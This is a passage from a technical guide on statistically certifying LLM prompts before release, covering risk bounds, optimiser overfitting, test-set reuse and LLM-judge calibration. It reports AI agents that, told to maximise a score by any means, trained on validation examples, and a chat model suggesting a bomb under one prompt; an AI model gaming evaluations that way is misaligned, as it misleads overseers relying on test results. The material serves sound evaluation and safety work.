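| Task and model | Data for the bound | What the bound limited |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short Python programs, CodeLlama 7B | 500 problems in each of 100 trials | Average failure rate of one prompt |
| Chat, Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) | 3,500 user messages, 20 prompts | Toxicity at the 92.5 percent quantile, limit 0.05 |
| Summarizing patients' questions, Falcon 40B | 500 questions | Gini coefficient of the loss, limit 0.33 |

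The chat experiment is closest to a release gate. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness score exceeded the toxicity limit on new data, while the most helpful prompt in the set the method returned stayed within it. The two prompts had nearly the same wording. The first told the model to "share wisdom, and be friendly", and the second told it to spread positivity and be kind. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb under the first prompt and refused under the second. In the medical experiment, the prompt that produced the best summaries on average spread its errors more unevenly than the one the method chose, so limiting inequality lowered average quality somewhat.

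None of the three experiments bounded a worst-case average, so they don't show how much data that takes in practice. The returned set can also be empty. In two further trials on news summaries with Llama 2 7B, the losses were between 0.8 and 0.85 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the bounds were too close to 1 to be useful.

### When the questions change

All these bounds assume that customers will ask the same kinds of questions as in the sample. Zollo and colleagues relax this assumption for a team that has graded answers to old questions but only ungraded questions from the new use. Their method trains a classifier to tell old questions from new ones and uses it to estimate a weight for each old question, which is how common it is in the new use relative to the old. It keeps each old example with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the remaining sample resembles the new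 use, and uses that sample to bound the loss. It then loosens the bound to allow for errors in the estimated weights.

Zollo and colleagues tried this with 40,000 scored answers to ordinary messages and 38,961 unscored messages that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The median toxicity on the provocative messages was 0.00083. The bound from the ordinary messages alone was 0.00078, which is too low. The adjusted bound of 0.01541 was correct but about 19 times the true median.

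The looseness matters more for rare faults than for a median. If the weights are uncertain by up to ε, the method has to allow for another ε/(1 − ε) of the answers that could be bad. With ε at 0.05, that is 5.3 percentage points, so no amount of grading would show that a prompt meets a 2 percent limit. The method also works only if the same question gets equally good answers in both settings. If the company changes its refund rules, the old grades are wrong and reweighting can't correct them. For the support assistant, grading a few hundred new questions is probably the better use of money.

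### When a program writes the prompts

Since 2023, teams have increasingly used optimisers to write prompts. An optimiser has a language model propose prompts, scores them on a small validation set and keeps the best, so one run can test dozens or hundreds of prompts.

The scores they report can be badly inflated. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran the optimiser GEPA, which rewrites a prompt after studying its failures, and rescored the prompt it returned on 600 questions it had never seen. With a validation set of only 16 questions, the average gains in accuracy over the starting prompt were as follows:

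| Task | Gain on the validation set | Gain on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. Part of the reason is that each prompt takes more evaluations to score on a larger set, so the optimiser tried fewer prompts. In longer runs, it had 91 candidates to choose from with the small set and 9 with the large one, yet the real gains were about the same. A small validation set can therefore be good enough for finding a prompt, as long as nobody treats its score as evidence for release.

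Small gains are the least trustworthy. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares the gain an optimiser reports with the gain luck would produce if no candidate were better than the original. In one run, the only edit the optimiser accepted raised the validation score by 0.8 points but lowered the score on a separate test by 6.2. In another, the validation score rose by 6.0 points, more than luck would explain, and most of that gain also appeared on the test.

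Some optimisers now try to avoid choosing a prompt that scored well by luck. *ESPO* (2026) tests about ten prompts on 30 examples, resamples those examples 20 times, and chooses the prompt that wins most often. This favours prompts whose lead doesn't depend on a few examples. But resampling adds no information about other questions, and 30 answers are too few to show at the stated confidence that a rate is below 2 percent, however the team reuses them.

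*PACE* (2026) instead accepts an edit only when a statistical test favours it over the current prompt, which caps the chance of accepting a worthless edit at α. In trials with small Qwen2.5 models, this cut the share of accepted edits that were false improvements from 30–100 percent to almost none. But the cap applies to each edit separately, so at α = 5 percent, a search through 200 worthless edits could still accept up to ten on average. When Hu and Tang compared several acceptance rules over whole runs, none produced better final prompts than keeping whichever prompt scored higher.

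*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct successor to Prompt Risk Control. It tests the optimiser's output without changing the optimiser. The goal is to find prompts that make a language model block attacks on a chatbot. The first procedure runs the optimiser, GEPA, 20 times on training data, then computes the exact binomial upper bound for each of the 20 prompts on separate data, with the Bonferroni correction. Among the prompts that pass, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless messages. The limit applies to the share of attacks missed, and the total allowed risk is 10 percent.

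On one set of attacks, with GPT-4o mini as the guard and a 20 percent limit on the miss rate, the chosen prompt missed 12 percent of new attacks and passed 86 percent of harmless texts. An ordinary GEPA run, which has no limit, produced a prompt that missed 33 percent of the attacks and passed 90 percent of the harmless texts. In every setting where the procedure returned a prompt, the miss rate on new data was within the limit.

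The procedure returned no prompt in four of twelve settings. Three of those had the strictest limit, 10 percent, which the correction for testing many prompts made harder to meet. With the smaller dataset's 149 test attacks, a prompt could miss at most 5 (3.4 percent) and still pass, whereas a single prompt tested against the same limit could have missed 9. A second procedure, which lets limited feedback from the test data shape new prompts, found a prompt in all twelve settings.

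Another way to make the search less demanding is to accept a weaker guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone describe searching 100 prompts for the shortest one that leads to sentiment errors on at most 20 percent of film reviews. The methods they compared limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad prompts among those that pass, to 10 percent. The method that found the shortest prompts also used another model's predictions of which prompts would be reliable to decide the order of testing.

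That guarantee suits a team that wants a pool of mostly good prompts, but it is a poor fit for a release gate, which promotes only one prompt. If ten prompts pass and one is bad, the bad share is only 10 percent. But the bad prompt may well be the shortest, and a team that always ships the shortest prompt would then ship it.

### Several limits that must all be met

When many prompts are tested, a bad candidate reaches production if any one of the tests goes wrong. But when a single prompt has to meet many limits, each test can use the full 5 percent, however many limits there are, because a prompt that breaks one limit still has to pass the test for that limit. The same applies to the separate limits for major and minor hallucinations in clinical notes.

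Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Farzaneh and Simeone prove the rule in a form that is easy to automate. For each limit, the team computes the probability that a prompt exactly at the limit would do at least as well as the candidate did. The team promotes the candidate if the largest of these probabilities is at most α.

Requiring a prompt to pass every test makes the gate more likely to block a good one. Suppose the team sets a 2 percent limit on each of five faults: hallucinations, biased answers, wrong refusals, leaked personal data and rude replies. A good prompt has a true rate of 1 percent for every fault, well within the limits, and each test has 80 percent power. If the tests are independent, the prompt passes all five with probability 0.8^5, or 33 percent, so the gate blocks it about two times in three.

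The prompt's actual chance of passing all five checks depends on how the faults occur together. If the samples that fail one check also fail the other four, the prompt could pass up to 80 percent of the time. If no sample fails more than one check, the five 20 percent chances of failure add up to 100 percent, and the prompt would never pass.

If the five tests are independent, each needs a power of 0.8^(1/5), or 95.6 percent, to bring the overall power back to 80 percent. At a true rate of 1 percent, that takes about 1,600 answers instead of 969. The same answers can be used to test all five limits, but reviewers have to check each answer for five faults.

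Raising α for each test would weaken the gate's guarantee. A prompt at the hallucination limit that almost never has the other four faults will pass their tests nearly every time, so its chance of promotion is close to the α of the hallucination test. The joint test is stricter when the other faults are more common. If the tests are independent, a prompt at the hallucination limit with a true rate of 1 percent for each of the other four faults is promoted only 0.05 × 0.8^4, or 2 percent, of the time. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions a higher α for each test as a way to make up for the low power. A safer way is to set limits only for faults that would really stop a release and to record the rest.

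If a prompt must meet every limit, the team needs to correct only for the number of prompts. With 20 prompts and five limits, each test runs at the 0.25 percent level and the zero-fault rule needs 297 answers. Zollo and colleagues count every pair of prompt and loss as a separate test, which would make 100 tests and require 377 answers. That stricter correction is necessary if the team wants to add the bounds into one overall score.

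## Using one test set for many releases

A team choosing among 20 prompts can compare them all at once, but releases come one after another, and each test result can influence the next candidate. If the support assistant's team tests every new prompt on the same questions, it has to account for what its developers learn from the results as well as for the number of tests.

Renggli and colleagues dealt with both problems in ease.ml/ci, which they describe as the first continuous integration system for machine learning. Continuous integration means merging code changes into a shared repository at least once a day and testing each one automatically. Unlike an ordinary software test, ease.ml/ci attaches a stated probability of error to its pass-or-fail result.

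### How ease.ml/ci decides

One team supplies the test set and writes the condition that a new model must meet, and another team develops the models. The condition can use three quantities: the accuracy of the new model (n), the accuracy of the old one (o), and the share of predictions that differ between them (d). A typical condition is

n − o > 0.02 +/- 0.01 and d < 0.1 +/- 0.01

The new model must be more than 2 points more accurate than the old one and change less than 10 percent of its predictions. The figure after "+/-" is the tolerance, ε, or how far a measurement may be from the true value. The system calculates how many test examples it needs to keep the measurements within their tolerances with probability 1 − δ.

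The first part of the condition is true if the measured gain in accuracy is above 3 points, false if it is below 1 point, and "unknown" in between. The user decides beforehand whether an unknown blocks the model (the "fp-free" setting, free of false positives) or lets it through (the "fn-free" setting, free of false negatives).

A hallucination gate needs fp-free. With a 2 percent limit and a tolerance of 1 point, fp-free promotes a prompt only if its observed rate is below 1 percent, while fn-free would promote one with an observed rate of 2.9 percent. Most of the users Renggli and colleagues describe wanted fn-free for minimum-accuracy checks meant to catch obviously broken models. That is a reasonable use, but fn-free puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to block the release.

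### Why a test set wears out

Developers learn a little about the test questions from every pass or fail. If a developer repeatedly makes small changes to a prompt and keeps only those that pass, the prompt will eventually suit the test questions better than it suits customers' questions in general, even if the developer has never seen the test questions.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who deliberately exploits test set reuse. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, learned only whether each one passed, and made further changes in the same direction whenever one did. With each test at α = 10 percent and no correction for reuse, the procedure approved at least one worse model in 75 percent of the simulations.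 By the end, the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

### How many labels each kind of feedback requires

ease.ml/ci protects against this by counting every candidate that the developers could possibly submit. If H is the number of releases, the count depends on what the developers learn along the way.

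Suppose first that the results go only to the team that owns the test set. The candidates then can't depend on the test questions, so there are H of them, and the union bound gives each an error probability of δ/H. For a condition on the new model's accuracy alone, Hoeffding's inequality then requires

N = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

labelled examples. With 32 releases, a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001) and a tolerance of 1 point, N is 63,381.

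If the developers see each pass or fail, the second candidate can take two forms, one for each result of the first test. The third can take four forms, and so on, which makes 2^H − 1 possible candidates over H releases. The developers will build only 32 of these, but the other possible candidates depend just as little on the test questions. Anyone who knew how the developers respond to each result could have listed them all before the first test. The union bound therefore works if each possible candidate has an error probability of δ/2^H, and the sample size becomes

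N = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

A third arrangement shows developers the results but replaces the test set after every pass. All earlier results on a set still in use are therefore fails, so developers can have seen only one sequence of results on it before each test. That leaves H possible candidates, the same number as with hidden results.

| What the developers learn | Possible candidates | Labels at 1 point of tolerance | Labels at 5 points |
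|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the set retires | 32 | 63,381 | 2,536 |
| Every result, with a new set after each pass | 32 per set | 63,381 per set | 2,536 per set |
| Every result, with one set throughout | about 4.3 billion | 156,956 | 6,279 |

Showing the results multiplies the number of possible candidates by more than 100 million but requires only about 2.5 times as many labels, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Separate test sets for each of the 32 releases would need more than 2 million labels for the same overall reliability.

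Replacing the test set after each pass saves labels only when passes are rare, for instance when a release must improve accuracy by 10 points to pass. If two of the first 31 releases pass, the team needs three sets, or about 190,000 labels, which is more than it would need for one set with all the results shown.

The team could also agree in advance to replace the set after a few passes, which limits the number of possible candidates. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses this kind of count for AI agents that develop machine-learning models. The agent may submit 50 models, learns only whether each one beats its best so far, and stops after seven improvements. There are about 14 million ways to arrive at the seventh improvement, compared with a million billion possible sequences of 50 yes-or-no answers. With 5,000 test examples and 95 percent confidence,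 the margin of error is about 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. By the same reasoning, a team with 32 releases that replaces its set after the fourth pass has 41,448 possible candidates and needs about 99,000 labels for a tolerance of 1 point.

Dividing the risk, α, equally among billions of candidates wastes most of it on candidates that nobody will build. Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead reassign a passing candidate's share of α to later tests. In a simulation where most changes were real improvements, with 800 test cases and up to 15 tests, equal division led to two approved changes on average. Reassigning α raised the average to 4.5, and their best method, which also accounts for the similarity between successive models, raised it to 5.5.

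All these counts assume that developers learn one yes-or-no answer per release. If a gate has five limits and developers see a separate verdict on each, there are 32 possible results per release instead of two. At 1 point of tolerance, the number of labels needed for 32 releases would rise from 157,000 to about 600,000. The team can avoid this increase by reporting only whether the candidate passed all five limits.

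Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that more detailed feedback can make results on a reused test set much more misleading. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that each sent every question to one of two models at random, then using the feedback to build a final system. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score, the final system led on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5 percent of trials on average. With scores for each task, this rose to 95.2 percent, even though the benchmark published them only for systems that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The attacker never saw a test question in either case. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, far more than any release team makes, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development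 causes the same problem.

### Saving labels by comparing two versions

Comparing two models takes many labels if the team estimates each accuracy separately. Each estimate has to be within half a percentage point of the true value for the difference to be within one point. The baseline method needs 267,385 labels to achieve this if results are hidden, and 641,684 if they are shown.

Renggli and colleagues cut these numbers by using the fact that successive versions usually agree. If at most 10 percent of predictions differ, the two models score the same on at least 90 percent of examples, and the variance of the difference in score is at most 0.1. Bennett's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account, gives

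N = (ln H + ln(4/δ)) / (p × h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) − u

and p is the largest share of predictions that may differ. With p at 0.1, the test needs about 29,000 labels with hidden results. Replacing ln H with H × ln 2 gives about 67,000 with results shown. The system checks that p is small enough by running both models on unlabelled examples, since nobody needs the right answers to see whether two predictions differ.

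The second saving comes from labelling only the examples on which the models disagree. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the example adds nothing to the difference. Only a tenth of the examples then need labels, or 2,188 per release, which Renggli and colleagues estimate as three hours' work at five seconds a label. That figure isn't corrected for reuse of the test set. Corrected for 32 releases, the same formula gives about 2,900 labels per release if the results are hidden and 6,800 if they are shown.

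They tried the system on eight models that one team had submitted in turn to a 2019 competition on detecting emotion in short messages. The organisers had published 5,509 labelled test items. Checking that each model beat the last by 2 points, with a tolerance of 2 points and a reliability of 0.998, would have taken 44,268 labels under Hoeffding's inequality. Because successive models differed on no more than 10 percent of predictions, the 5,509 items were enough. When results were shown after every submission, the same items supported a tolerance of 2.2 points.

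Renggli and colleagues tried three versions of the condition, and under each one the system kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth. This matched the accuracy on the test items, although the developers would have wanted to ship their last model. The replay shows that the method can work with a realistic amount of data, but one sequence of eight models can't show whether the error rate is as low as 0.2 percent.

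### What carries over to prompts and free text

The method carries over directly when a prompt produces one of a few fixed answers, such as whether to approve a refund. In emotion detection, a label records the right answer to a test item, so the team can use it to score every later model. But when a prompt produces free text, a reviewer's grade applies to one answer only, and a new prompt will answer the same question in new words. Reusing the support assistant's questions therefore saves the team from collecting new ones, but doesn't save any grading.

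This reverses the cost comparison. The table applies the exact binomial rule to the 2 percent hallucination limit for 32 releases. Each test uses enough answers to give a prompt with a true rate of 1 percent an 80 percent chance of passing.

| Questions | 5% risk of false promotion applies to | Answers to grade per release | Over 32 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| New for each release | Each release separately | 969 | 31,000 |
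| New for each release | All 32 together | about 2,300 | 74,000 |
| Reused, results hidden | All 32 together | about 2,300 | 74,000 |
| Reused, results shown | All 32 together | about 9,000 | 290,000 |

Developers can see every result without any extra grading if each release is tested on new questions. If the questions are reused, showing developers the results means the team has to grade about four times as many answers for the same guarantee. A support assistant receives new questions every day, so its team should normally draw a new sample for each release. Reuse makes more sense when questions are scarce, as with cases written by specialists, or when grading costs almost nothing.

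The label savings are also harder to obtain because free-text answers often change even when the system does not. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) repeatedly asked a question-answering system the same 400 questions without changing the model, prompt or retrieved documents. Two answers to the same question differed in wording 74.75 percent of the time but in meaning only 10.9 percent of the time, as judged by a language model. When they enlarged the document collection the system searched, the figures rose to 81.2 and 21.1 percent. A condition that allows 10 percent of answers to change would block an identical copy of this system, whether it counted changes in wording or in meaning.

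If the team compared meanings and accepted changes in up to 21 percent of answers, it would need about 9,500 labels per release instead of 2,188. Skipping the unchanged answers would also be risky. These were short factual answers, and two longer replies can agree on the refund period while only one includes a made-up fee.

Counting changes in the verdict (faulty or not faulty) avoids the problem of wording. Verdicts also change often on ordinary benchmarks. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compared prompts before and after automatic optimisation and found that the answers to between 6 and 35 percent of test questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In one case, 17 of 49 verdicts changed although the total number of correct answers fell by one.

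Verdicts on rare faults cannot change often. If the old and new prompts each hallucinate on 2 percent of questions, their verdicts can differ on at most 4 percent. With p at 0.04, and again with 1 point of tolerance, Bennett's inequality gives a test set of about 12,000 answers if results are hidden and 28,000 if they are shown. Low variance therefore still reduces the number of answers needed for free text, provided the team has evidence that both rates are low. However, the team cannot save work by labelling only changes, because it has to grade both answers to find out whether the verdict changed.

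A team could grade fewer answers for each release if it could easily predict which ones an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compares possible predictors, including the model's confidence and how far the update shifts its output probabilities. As the title states, none of them works universally, so a team that graded only the flagged answers could miss new faults.

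Single runs are also unreliable for finding the questions that got worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran two pairs of small models ten times on each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Between versions, the chance of a correct answer reliably changed on 21 percent of questions in one pair and 28 percent in the other, while overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 points. In the first pair, comparing one run per question missed 42 percent of the reliable changes. This matters less for the gate, because one run per question still gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate. But a developer who wants to know which topics got worse needs repeated runs.

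### How much overfitting happens in practice

The 2^H correction covers the worst case, which is often much more severe than what happens in ordinary development. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text classifiers to measure the effect of choosing training settings by their test scores. This inflated the scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than other sources of noise, such as how the data was split. The ranking of models barely changed when every model had the same advantage.

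That is reassuring for comparing two versions that developers have tuned equally on the test set, but less so for a fixed limit, where the absolute rate matters. If reuse makes a true rate of 2.3 percent look like 1.8 percent, the ranking of prompts may stay the same while a prompt over the limit looks acceptable.

Experiments by Bertran and colleagues suggest that access to the test examples and pressure to score well contribute more to overfitting than reuse alone. Their AI agents showed little overfitting when they received only scores or yes-or-no answers, even over hundreds of attempts. The researchers then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

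The same leak can easily happen through prompts. If a developer reads a failed test question about gift cards and adds a sentence about gift cards to the prompt, the developer has learned far more from the test than one yes-or-no answer. Mitra and Mahmud measured an extreme version, in which the optimiser's feedback included the test questions. Accuracy on those questions was 95.3 percent, compared with 73.4 percent when the feedback left them out. In their ordinary runs, the optimiser used the validation questions but not the test questions, and the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions.

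Most of the improvement was therefore real. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) found something similar after tuning prompts on 24 tasks and testing the result on 500 others that shared no topics with them. The score on the new tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24.

No correction for feedback can account for contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions. Bertran and colleagues point out that their guarantee assumes information about the test set reaches the model only through the feedback. The support team could break that assumption by publishing its test questions, because the provider's next model might train on them. The safest questions are private ones that customers asked after the model's training cutoff.

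### When to replace the questions

ease.ml/ci raises an alarm when the test set has served its planned number of releases, or after a pass if the team chose that arrangement. The developers then receive the old set for their own experiments, and the other team supplies a new one. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) describes the planned number as a budget of reuses. Karlas, Interlandi and colleagues (2020), in *Building Continuous Integration Services for Machine Learning*, fitted a system of this kind into existing development tools.

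The budget covers only the feedback the team planned to give. If a developer reads the failed answers, or the questions appear in public, the team should retire the set at once, however many releases remain. The prompt can also show signs of overfitting. *TextReg* (2026) reports that overfitted prompts often grow longer and collect narrow instructions that fit particular examples. A team whose support prompt has gained a dozen sentences about unusual refunds should test it on new questions, even if it has just passed on the old ones.

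Developers still need failures they can study. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of important cases and past failures, which runs again whenever the model, the prompt or the documents change. Each run checks for new breaches, such as factual errors or leaked data, without requiring identical text. The support team could let its developers read the whole set, because its only purpose is to catch known faults that return. To test the 2 percent limit, the team would use a separate random sample of recent questions, which the developers see only after the gate decision.

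## When a language model does the grading

The gates described so far need people to grade hundreds or thousands of answers. A judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers, could grade 10,000 of the support assistant's answers overnight at little cost. But judges make mistakes, and with a limit of 2 percent, those mistakes can easily outnumber the faults the gate is meant to measure.

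Two rates describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of faulty answers that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. A judge with an FPR of 5 percent flags 5 percent of the answers from a flawless prompt, so a gate that compared the flagged share with the 2 percent limit would block every candidate. If a judge instead never flags good answers but misses half of the faulty ones, a prompt that hallucinates in 3 percent of its answers passes, because only 1.5 percent are flagged.

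### Converting the limit

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues build the judge's mistakes into the limit. If a candidate's true rate is p, the judge flags on average a share FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p of its answers. As long as the judge flags faulty answers more often than good ones, p is below τ exactly when the flagged share is below a converted limit:

τ′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × τ

Nobody knows the judge's TPR and FPR exactly, so people label a small calibration set and the judge grades the same answers. Comparing the two sets of grades gives estimates of both rates. The judge then grades a much larger sample of N answers by itself, and the gate promotes the candidate if the flagged share in that sample is below a passing score c. With m₁ faulty and m₀ good answers in the calibration set, and α at 5 percent, the passing score is

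c = τ′ − 1.645 × √(τ′(1 − τ′)/N + τ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − τ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀)

The expression under the root adds the variances from the sample of N answers, the estimate of TPR and the estimate of FPR. A small calibration set makes this sum larger and the passing score lower, so the gate is harder to pass when a team knows little about its judge.

### What calibration costs at a 2 percent limit

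Suppose the support assistant's judge has an estimated TPR of 90 percent and FPR of 5 percent, based on 20 faulty and 200 good answers. It then grades 10,000 more. The 2 percent limit on faulty answers converts to a limit of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 6.7 percent, on flagged answers. The standard error is 1.54 percentage points, so the assistant passes if the judge flags at most about 4.2 percent of the answers.

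The judge flags 5 percent of answers even when none are faulty, so a flawless prompt can normally pass only if the calibration set happens to overstate the FPR. If the team repeated the whole procedure many times with new samples, it would block a flawless prompt about three times in four. Uncertainty about the FPR makes up 97 percent of the variance, so having the judge grade more answers would hardly help. The team needs more labels on good answers:

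| Candidate's true rate | Chance of promotion | Good labelled answers needed with the judge | Labels needed without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | about 460 | 149 at most |
| 0% | 80% | about 1,160 | 149 at most |
| 1% | 80% | about 11,700 | 969 |

With human labels alone, the flawless prompt would pass every time with 149 answers. For the prompt with a true rate of 1 percent, using the judge takes twelve times as much human work. Even with unlimited judged answers and a perfectly known TPR, the team would need about 3,900 human-labelled good answers, four times as many labelled answers as it would need without a judge.

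If 1 percent of answers are faulty, people also have to label about 2,000 random answers to find the 20 faulty ones. But the test depends much less on the faulty answers than on the good ones. The most efficient calibration set for this judge at the 2 percent limit has about 36 good answers for every faulty one, according to a formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026).

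### When a judge saves human labels

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge-based test has more power than a direct test on the same human labels. For large samples, with the human labels drawn at random from the candidate's answers, it is

(TPR − FPR)² > [τ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − τ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p)] / (p(1 − p))

For the support assistant's judge and a prompt with a true rate of 1 percent, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 5.0, so the judge-based test would need about seven times as many human labels as the direct one. If the TPR stayed at 90 percent, the FPR would have to fall below about 0.45 percent for the judge to save any labels. Even a judge that caught every fault would have to flag fewer than about 1 percent of good answers. As a rule of thumb, the judge's FPR has to be lower than the candidate's true failure rate.

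A similar condition appears in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). If a judge is equally accurate on good and faulty answers, it must be more accurate to save labels when faults are rarer. Being right 85 percent of the time is enough when half the answers are faulty, but the judge must be right 93 percent of the time when 10 percent are faulty, and 99 percent of the time when 1 percent are.

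Few judges have met these conditions, even where faults were common. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None qualified, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini qualified on AlpacaEval, an easier task. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. This would have reduced the number of human labels needed for 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images.

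Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which judges qualify. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84 percent of the time, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as grading GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly every answer. The problem is worse at a 2 percent fault rate, where a judge that never flags anything is 98 percent accurate.

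Choi and colleagues also calculate when a judge saves money. Saving money is harder than saving labels because the judge also costs money to run. Their calculation leaves out the cost of finding enough faulty answers to calibrate the judge on, which would be the largest expense for a team with a 2 percent limit.

### How the test did in experiments

Feng and colleagues ran simulations with a limit of 25 percent, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, then ran tests on three public datasets. For two, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, small models classified online comments as toxic or not, and a wrong classification counted as a fault. For SafeRLHF, a fault was an unsafe reply from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They repeated each test 1,000 times with fresh samples and a range of limits.

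The rate of false promotions stayed at about 5 percent. With capable judges, the judge-based test blocked far fewer good models than the direct test did, but with weak judges it could block more. A version given the judge's true TPR and FPR beat every practical method, a difference Feng and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap". Prediction-powered methods, which use the same two samples differently, often did better than the judge-based test, especially when the judge was poor. Feng and colleagues defend their test as a diagnostic because it shows how good the judge is and which kind of mistake it makes.

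On Jigsaw, they also improved the judging by running two judges with different prompts and counting a fault only when both flagged it. A support team could try the same, since it needs a lower false positive rate more than a higher true positive rate.

One of their worked cases shows how the test can certify a bad classifier. A classifier of hateful posts had a true error rate of 41 percent, and the limit was 30 percent. In a calibration set of 25 posts, the judge caught all 8 errors but also flagged 9 of the 17 correct classifications, which put its FPR at 53 percent and the converted limit at 67 percent. In the large sample, the judge flagged only 44.7 percent of classifications, which was below the converted limit, so the classifier passed. The direct test on the same 25 posts did not certify it. The judge's figures are inconsistent, because a judge that flags 53 percent of correct classifications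 and all incorrect ones must flag at least 53 percent overall. A gate could check for this and refuse to promote a model when the flagged share is clearly below the estimated FPR.

The 5 percent cap is also only approximate. The proof bounds the risk of false promotion by 5 percent plus terms that shrink with the square roots of the sample sizes, and Feng and colleagues say the method is weaker when failures are rare or the calibration set is very small. Suppose a judge never flags good answers and catches 70 percent of faulty ones, and the calibration set has five faulty answers. The judge has a 17 percent chance of catching all five. When it does, the formula treats the TPR as 100 percent with no uncertainty, and a candidate at the 2 percent limit passes almost every time. The true risk of false promotion is therefore about 17 percent. With 20 faulty answers, it is about 7 percent. Feng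 and colleagues suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

### Correcting the rate instead of the limit

The same equation can be solved for p. This gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

estimated true rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the support assistant's judge flags 5.85 percent of answers, the estimate is (5.85 − 5)/0.85, or 1 percent. Lee and colleagues apply this correction to judges and add a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both samples. They also add one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration count, so five faults caught out of five become six out of seven, and the catch rate is no longer treated as perfect. In simulations with 200 calibration labels, 95 percent intervals from raw judge scores almost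 never contained the true rate, while the corrected ones did about 95 percent of the time. The corrected intervals were wide, though, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points on Chatbot Arena.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's rate on the large sample and adds the human rate minus the judge's rate on the calibration set. It doesn't estimate TPR or FPR. Suppose the judge flags 6 percent of 10,000 answers. On 300 of those answers, chosen at random, it flags 7 percent and people find faults in 2 percent. The PPI estimate is 6 + (2 − 7), or 1 percent.

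PPI++ is a refinement that gives the judge a weight λ:

estimated true rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the calibration set)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 removes the judge's grades from the estimate. The method uses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. For the support assistant's judge, λ would be about 0.25, which makes the estimate 2 + 0.25 × (6 − 7), or 1.75 percent.

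Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ matches the most efficient estimator for yes-or-no grades. This helps explain why prediction-powered methods did so well in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. The variance formulas from Chen and colleagues give the number of human labels each method needs, as a multiple of the number needed without a judge:

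| Method | TPR 90%, FPR 5%, 2% of answers faulty | TPR 95%, FPR 1%, 2% faulty | TPR 90%, FPR 5%, 50% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.4 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| PPI | 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| PPI++ | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

These figures assume unlimited judged answers. Only PPI++ saves labels with the support assistant's judge, and it saves less than a quarter of them. All three methods would save labels with a judge that had a TPR of 95 percent and an FPR of 1 percent.

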